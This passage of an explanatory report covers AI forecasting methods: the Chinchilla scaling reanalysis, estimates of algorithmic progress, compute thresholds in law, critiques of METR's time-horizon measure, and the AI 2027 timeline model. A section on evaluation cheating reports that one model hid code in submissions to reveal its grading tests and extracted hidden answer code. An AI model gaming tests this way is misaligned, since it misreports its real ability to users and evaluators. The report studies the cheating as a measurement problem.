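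The original confidence intervals were impossibly narrow. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β / (α + β), and Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for this exponent of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower requires 2,500 times as much data. That would be about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. (The reanalysis prints this sum as 240 × 2116, which is only about 508,000. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

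### What went wrong, and what the correction changed

Most of the poor fit came from rounding. The published paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to the power β, rounding it this slightly still inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even with the unrounded values, the original formula fitted significantly worse than the new one.

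Borgeaud, one of the original lead authors, confirmed the other cause. The team's program averaged the errors over all data points instead of summing them, which made the quantity it was minimising so small that the search stopped before finding the best parameters. The team estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data. Those searches also stopped early, with the parameters still near their starting values, so the results barely varied and looked very precise.

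*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, repeated the reanalysis's data extraction directly from the PDF and found that Besiroglu and colleagues had misplaced some labels on the vertical axis. The blogger's first attempt was also slightly off, because a line that seemed to mark 40 billion parameters was at 39.554 billion, as correspondence with Besiroglu and Erdil revealed. Refitting with the corrected axis gave an E of 1.80, an α of 0.33 and a β of 0.37, all within about one standard error of the reanalysis's estimates.

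For developers, the correction mostly confirmed existing practice. With Chinchilla's compute, 70 tokens per parameter would have meant a model of about 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, this would have wasted only about 15% of the compute. The recommendations diverge for larger runs, however, and at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected one is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

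The correction matters far more to a forecaster who defines a target by its loss. This table gives the compute needed to reach three levels of loss under each set of parameters. It assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between model size and training data, and it uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per model parameter per token.

| Target loss | Original parameters | Corrected parameters | Delay at fivefold growth |
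|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 years |
| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.0 years |
| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | never | – |

Most of the difference comes from E, which hardly affects the best ratio of data to parameters. The corrected E is uncertain by ±0.03, so the requirement for a loss of 1.85 could easily be wrong by a factor of several hundred. These 240 points don't establish whether a loss of 1.80 is reachable.

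Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the same models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with either set of counts, or with a third, still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying all the counts by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to each count, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. Similarly, an error in a compute trend is fairly harmless if it is common to all models, but it changes the trend's slope if it differs between small and large models, or old and new ones.

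### How fast do algorithms improve?

Training compute leaves records such as chip orders and power bills, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress. Their estimates depend on what they count as equal performance and what else they hold fixed. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to between 16-fold and 60-fold.

An estimate of about three times a year, by Ho and colleagues (2024), leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include it by using METR's time horizon as their measure of performance. They compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in a family share the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as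 long. Actual horizons have grown faster than this can explain, and the rest is their estimate of algorithmic progress:

growth of algorithms = growth of horizon / γ − growth of training compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic, and γ is 0.454, meaning the horizon grows by 0.454% when compute grows by 1%. The result is about 3.5 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. But its 95% interval, converted from logarithms, runs from 1.9 to 37 times a year, so it does not rule out much of the higher range.

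The start date matters even more. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 3.4-fold a year with METR's 197-day doubling time for the whole series since 2019, and about 100-fold with the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Better algorithms probably don't account for all of the 100-fold figure, because the formula counts everything that lengthens horizons apart from training compute as algorithmic progress, including letting a model compute for longer on each task. The value of γ also comes from two older model families and may be too low for newer systems.

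The range of 16 to 60 times a year comes from a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and describes how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some AI system already has. Catching up is easier than being first because developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a stronger model. Their total also leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. The rate is therefore useful for predicting when smaller companies will match today's best systems, but it would exaggerate how fast the frontier itself will advance.

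Estimates also differ because some improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and co-authors found gains that appear only at large scale, so an experiment with small models would miss them. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power −a with an old algorithm and to the power −b with a new one, and that the two perform equally well at compute C₀. The saving from the new algorithm at compute C is then

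saving = (C / C₀)^(b/a − 1)

If b is 25% larger than a, the new algorithm saves no compute at C₀. At 100 times C₀, the old algorithm would need 3.2 times as much compute to match it, and at a million times C₀, 32 times as much. If developers increase their compute fivefold a year, the measured saving grows by half every year even if nobody invents anything new. A forecaster who projects compute and algorithmic progress separately would miss this connection and expect algorithms to keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slows.

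### What happens to time horizons if compute slows?

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need compute to run experiments. Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, E the compute used for experiments (not the E of the Chinchilla law), and A the gain from better algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. The model has two equations:

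Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The second is a standard equation from the economics of research. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla law either.)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. For this rate to be steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so β times the growth of A must equal λ times the growth of E. Algorithms therefore end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If companies also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, then

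growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute will halve the growth of time horizons.

The comparison of Llama and Qwen models gives only weak support for a constant γ. A single slope explains about 91% of the variation within the groups of results. The horizons level off slightly for the largest models, possibly because the Llama models all used the same data regardless of size. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raises the share explained to 95%. An auditor would want to know which parameters that adjustment used.

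Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In that forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028, and then growth slows. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030. Simple extrapolation gives a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, while their model gives 2033. At 80% reliability, their model reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than simple extrapolation does. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress they require happens before compute growth slows.

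If γ falls as compute grows instead of staying constant, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main estimates of the delay as a lower bound if returns are diminishing. But their model is pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the number and ability of researchers have no effect on algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that the model applies only until such a process begins.

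They also tried adding human researchers. With their estimates, halving the growth of compute would then slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference depends on OpenAI's staff growing only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems can do research too, research labour could grow faster. With the same parameters, it would have to grow 8.4-fold a year to cancel out the slowdown completely if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year.

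No company can hire that fast, but one might be able to run enough AI systems that do the work of researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The dollar value of agent use is a poor measure of research labour, and this pace can't last long. Still, staff numbers alone no longer measure how much research labour a company has.

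Which model is more accurate depends mainly on whether more labour can make up for fewer experiments. The version with researchers assumes that it can, and that the same percentage increase in labour always offsets a given percentage cut in experiments. If progress requires large training experiments that thinking can't replace, even a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips, and the original model would be about right.

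Measurements since November 2025 cast doubt on the seven-year delay, but they cannot settle the question because the projected slowdown has not started yet. METR's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, which leaves 5.7 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon in autumn 2027, before the growth of compute slows, so there would be no delay. At one every 197 days, AI would reach it in mid-2029 if compute kept growing as before. Halving the growth of compute from the start of 2028 would delay this by about a year and a half.

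The faster doubling of time horizons since 2024 is also a problem for the derivation, which requires time horizons and compute to grow at constant rates. Epoch still describes training compute as growing a steady fivefold a year since 2020. Unless total research compute at the leading companies has grown much faster since 2024, something the model leaves out must have lengthened time horizons.

### Which models will the law cover?

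Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper reports that in July 2024 only one model available in the EU had officially crossed that threshold, though outside estimates put a few others above it.

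*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will rise quickly, reaching 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. It projects 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the same date, and gives both ranges with 90% confidence. It starts from the total compute available for AI and divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, assuming that the split follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

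Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest training run. In its median scenario, that run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030. The forecasters then assume that other models will trail the largest one in roughly the same pattern as in the past. They project how many models will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
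|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 528 |

A regulator would need a much larger staff for 528 models than for 61. Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis suggests that this difference depends less on spending on the largest cluster than on how many models developers release and how their sizes are distributed. By 2030 the largest runs will be far above 10²⁶ FLOP in any case. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In the aggressive scenario, Epoch attributes this fall entirely to reporting delays and extrapolates the earlier growth of 25% a year. In the conservative scenario, it adds only three or four models to the yearly total each year.

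Epoch also revised the scenarios after a first version implied that AI training would need an implausible amount of electricity in 2030. It cut the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, from roughly $300 billion, and by half in the aggressive one. This is a sensible use of outside evidence, and Epoch discloses it, but the final figures were adjusted to fit electricity supply, so electricity supply cannot serve as an independent check on them.

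Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their broad agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. Both probably undercount models, because small ones often don't qualify as notable. Epoch counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so a regulator who counted each version separately would get a higher number from the same training runs.

Better algorithms also allow models below a fixed compute threshold to become more capable. Epoch cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. After four years, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could match one that would have needed between 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities has a reason to keep or even lower the threshold, while one with a small staff has a reason to raise it.

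Lawmakers could raise the threshold every year to keep pace with the largest models, but then they would have to write a growth rate into the law. Epoch's figures for the ten largest models since 2018 give annual growth of 4.2-fold or 3.3-fold, depending on whether Epoch counts AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would reach 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2028 at the higher rate and 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower one. The higher threshold would exempt a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, and the lower one would cover it.

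## How sound is the time-horizon measure that many forecasts extrapolate?

A time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model, whereas training compute is a definite number of operations, even when a company keeps it secret. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them, and what curve METR fitted. Forecasts that extrapolate it, such as AI 2027 and the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, depend on the same things.

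### From task results to a time horizon

METR's task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. An AI system then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR records each attempt as pass or fail.

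METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Alexander Barry gives the formula in a research note for METR (2026). With natural logarithms it simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other reliability:

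horizon at reliability p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and Barry's figures imply a β of about 0.6. At 50% reliability, (1 − p) / p is 1, so the horizon is 12 hours. At 80%, (1 − p) / p is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.099, and multiplying that by 12 hours gives a horizon of about 1.2 hours. A steeper curve with a β of 1 would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of three hours.

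The 80% horizon is therefore not measured separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, warns in a note for METR (2026) that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. If a system gets better at very hard tasks, its fitted curve can flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon.

### METR's check of its own method

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data justified. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Barry then tested the other choices in the method, mostly on Opus 4.6. That model had the longest 50% horizon at the time, so METR's few long tasks constrained its curve the least.

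| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Same slope β for every AI system | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | just over 2 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

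Four of these figures follow from percentage changes that Barry reports, so they are approximate.

In the third row, better performance on short tasks surprisingly cuts the 50% horizon by a quarter. This happens because the program fits the curve that makes the actual results most probable, and a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50%. A few odd failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

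Dropping the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

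He found that reasonable alternatives generally stay within METR's published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. An error of this size hardly affects a forecast if it is proportionally the same for all models. For example, the adjustment for errors in human times cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. Cutting every horizon by that much would remove 0.64 of a doubling and delay the forecast by two to four months, depending on which of METR's two doubling times is used. However, the adjustment barely changes the horizons of models from before Opus 4.5. If it lowers the newest horizon by 36% and leaves one from a year earlier unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days becomes 106.

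### Does every tenfold gain mean the same?

METR's headline method gives each AI system its own slope. Barry found that a single slope for all of them better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score and separate scores for the 50% and 80% horizons, and calculated each score under three weightings of the tasks. The shared slope beat METR's specification on 11 of the 12 resulting metrics, apparently because separate slopes add more noise than information.

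Both of those methods assume that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve f, which all the AI systems share:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the AI system's ability and b is the shared slope. A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from the value predicted from its length and family. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope method on all 12 metrics.

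The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a typical 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The curve may be flat there because people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. When METR reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts, reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer took up 25–75% of the time on many tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

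Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. Their model doesn't use release dates, and they describe the growth as an entirely empirical finding. Most of their model's improvement is for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

Their result still raises a question about the fast doubling time since 2024. METR put the horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about six minutes, so the first two doublings after it may have been unusually easy. Later models are somewhat reassuring, because METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but still much faster than the long-run trend, although two models with such wide intervals are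 too little evidence to answer the question.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities a in their fuller model. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks more closely than it tracks the length of task that a system can complete. These two quantities diverge wherever f is not a straight line, and nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. A forecaster who extrapolates to horizons of months assumes that f stays straight.

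Another critic doubts that any chart of AI progress has a meaningful vertical axis. If ability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all previous AI progress. If ability rose with the logarithm of the horizon, the same step would be a little over one doubling, like many before it. We cannot tell from the data which scale is right. This objection weakens claims that AI is getting better "exponentially", but it matters less for a forecast of when the horizon will reach a given length. Such a forecast requires the trend to continue and a reason to think that the chosen length matters.

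### How long do the tasks take people?

The harshest published criticism concerns the measurements of how long the tasks take people. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, January 2026) argues that these measurements are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50–$100 an hour, which rewarded slow work, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. When METR tried out some issues from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals.

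METR did not comment before the article appeared, but Kwa's note from the same month addresses some of the same points. He accepts that top engineers would be faster and thinks consistency matters more than the exact convention. Some conventions also shorten the recorded times. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%, and counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also raise them.

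The 5-to-18-fold gap partly reflects a difference in what the times measure. METR says its times are for people with little context, such as new hires or freelancers. Its horizons are therefore too long for a company that wants to know whether AI can replace an engineer who already knows the code.

If METR's task times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't constant, because experts would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR's task lengths run from one second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, or 16.7 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks were five times too long, those for the shortest were right, and the error grew steadily in between, correcting it would remove 2.3 of those doublings and raise a doubling time of 197 days to about 229. But if the whole error arose between 6 and 320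 minutes, the range that METR's estimates covered from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 150.

METR's defence therefore works much better for the long-run trend than for the recent one. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates for those tasks are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

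METR used an expert's estimate of task length for 29% of tasks, because it could not get valid timings or too few people succeeded. Barry compared such estimates with real timings where both existed and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Witkin is right that METR's published intervals leave this error out, and Barry is less sure about it than about any other source of uncertainty he lists. He thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

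### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for just five of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the original collection already had too few long tasks, with only 14 that took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but on none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. A reader who re-estimated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve got wider uncertainty intervals but a similar overall trend.

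When METR (2026) enlarged the collection of tasks, its time-horizon estimates for the same models changed. The largest fall was 57%, for one version of GPT-4 (from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes), and the largest rise was 55%, for GPT-5 (from 138 to 214 minutes). Between the releases of these two models, the horizon doubled every 159 days when measured on the old tasks and every 109 days when measured on the new ones.

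Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But AI systems soon caught up with the new tasks too, so METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours.

METR's tracker still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current collection in September 2026 and had added no model since Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research updates, mentions no successor up to mid-November, though METR publishes its main results elsewhere. Long tasks take a lot of work to build and even more to time. METR staff say the human timings so far, although incomplete, took several researcher-years. A set of longer tasks that METR developed with Epoch AI turned out to be less representative than the existing ones, and AI systems could solve part of it before it was finished. Staff are also studying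 measures that don't need human timings, such as having AI systems judge how hard a task is.

### Which growth curve do the data support?

A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 tested four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One gives exponential growth in time horizons, two give faster growth, and one gives growth that eventually levels off. All four fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but their forecasts differed sharply. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month.

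METR staff replied that its data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the other shapes looked unlikely to fit those early years. The analyst then added the older data and again found little difference in fit. The choice of shape must therefore depend mostly on something other than METR's data, such as a theory of what drives progress.

METR's case against a curve that levels off is weaker than its case for an exponential over a straight line. METR says it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when such a curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. This instability is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

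### When the model cheats

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule for scoring cheating affected the time-horizon estimate more than any choice of curve did. METR (2026) counts exploits and forbidden shortcuts as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

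| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Delay in reaching this horizon from 11.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | – |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 0.6–1.4 years |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | at least 1.1–2.5 years |

The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from the first figure to each of the others at METR's two doubling times. A forecaster's choice of scoring rule could therefore move a forecast date by more than two years.

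Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting each as a success assumes that it could. If METR caught all the cheating, the model's honest ability lies between the two resulting estimates. Excluding the attempts works only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding them removes mostly failures and overstates its ability. In this case, the exclusion also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

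METR could reduce the statistical part of this problem by fixing the bugs, or by rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions, since it believes prompt wording affects how often models cheat. The rest depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who plans to delegate programming should count a stolen answer as a failure, because real work has no hidden answer to steal. A security team may consider the exploits the most important result, but it would do better to report them separately than to convert them into hours of software work.

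METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way to assess a model's risks when the measurement fails, but a forecaster cannot use the judgement as new evidence for the trend because it relies partly on that trend.

### Choosing a reliability level

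Evidence can settle whether AI systems should share a slope, because one method predicts new results better than the other. It cannot settle whether to use the 50% or the 80% horizon. Suppose that a success by the AI is worth G to the user and a failure costs L. Delegating a task is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that the success rate must be above

L / (G + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, automating a task is worthwhile when the model succeeds more than 50% of the time. That threshold rises to 80% if a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, and to 98% if it does 49 times as much. A programmer who can check the result in a minute has little use for the 80% horizon, while someone automating payments may need a success rate far above 80%. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at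 least 98%.

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, 1.2 hours at 80% and about one minute at 98%. The last figure is unreliable because it comes from the part of the curve that fits worst. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system would have a 99% horizon of zero.

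If 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at similar rates, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays each milestone by about the same amount of time. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon. That gap is 3.3 doublings, or between ten months and 1.8 years of growth. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could therefore differ by that much if they use different reliability thresholds.

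The definition in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), doesn't specify whether a system at its 50% horizon always succeeds on half the tasks or has a 50% chance on each. The results lie between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

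How much retrying helps depends on how a system's successes are spread across tasks. If it has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Extra attempts help much less when, on most tasks, the system either reliably succeeds or reliably fails. A user who can predict which tasks the system will complete could also delegate far more than its average success rate suggests.

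The Bayesian reanalysis drew a related distinction between the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length and the average success rate over all tasks of that length. The second definition gives a shorter 80% horizon because very hard tasks pull the average down. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first gave 21 minutes and the second less than one minute, while METR had published 15 minutes. The analyst first claimed that METR's figure used roughly the first definition. METR staff replied that it was closer to the second, since their curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, and the analyst withdrew the claim. A METR statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's, so it is disputed whether METR's horizons are too long or too short. Switching definitions changes forecast dates less than one might expect from the gap between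 the horizons. In one of the analyst's scenarios, it moved the average arrival date from June 2030 to April 2031.

Users also have to decide which kind of work they care about. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a reply to readers on the news site Transformer, Witkin objected that these comparisons share many of METR's original flaws, because annotators guessed many of the task lengths and AI companies train their models for the same benchmarks. His objection weakens the evidence that progress is similar across fields. The differences in horizon length between fields are much larger than any of the corrections to METR's curves, so a forecaster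 who wants to know when AI can do office work should start from a horizon measured on office work.

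## What did the reanalysis of the AI 2027 timeline model find?

The timeline model behind AI 2027 extends METR's 80% time horizon from minutes to months or years. In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal checked both the model's write-up and its code, which is public and about 300 lines long, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The forecasters replied in a comment that month and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of the criticisms, but correcting the mistakes that critics had found moved one of their medians by more than two years.

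### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, has five steps:

1. Start in spring 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Draw a doubling time, a shape for the growth curve, and the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.
3. Work out how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would lengthen the horizon that much.
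4. Add a few months for developers to make the system cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the wait, because AI systems will speed up AI research.

The other method, "benchmarks-and-gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for several obstacles, such as learning to handle large and complex code. The forecasters preferred this method. With Lifland's parameters, the median was August 2027 for time-horizon extension and December 2028 for benchmarks-and-gaps.

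Progress accelerates in the model for two separate reasons, which the blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says confused him at first. AI speeds up research in every simulation, so doubling times shrink even in the simulations labelled "exponential", and the forecasters have since added a note to their write-up to explain this. In the simulations with superexponential growth, each doubling of the horizon also takes less progress than the one before.

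### A curve that becomes infinite

The write-up described the superexponential curve in a sentence, without an equation, so titotal derived one. Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

t = T₀ × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n gives

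n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

After n doublings, the starting horizon H₀ has grown to H₀ × 2^n, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With the model's median T₀ of 4.5 months, that is 45 months after the start, in about January 2029. The starting horizon, H₀, does not affect that date because it does not appear in T₀/α.

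A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. This table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' median thresholds, before steps 4 and 5:

| Curve and starting horizon | To 250 hours (Jurkovic) | To 20,000 hours (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
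| Exponential, from 15 minutes | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential, from 15 minutes | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 234 months |
| Superexponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 45 months |

Starting from a time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the predicted date by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only 8 to 15 months on the superexponential curve. The table also shows why Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree so much about the required horizon and still get similar dates. On the superexponential curve, a horizon 80 times as long takes less than eight extra months to reach.

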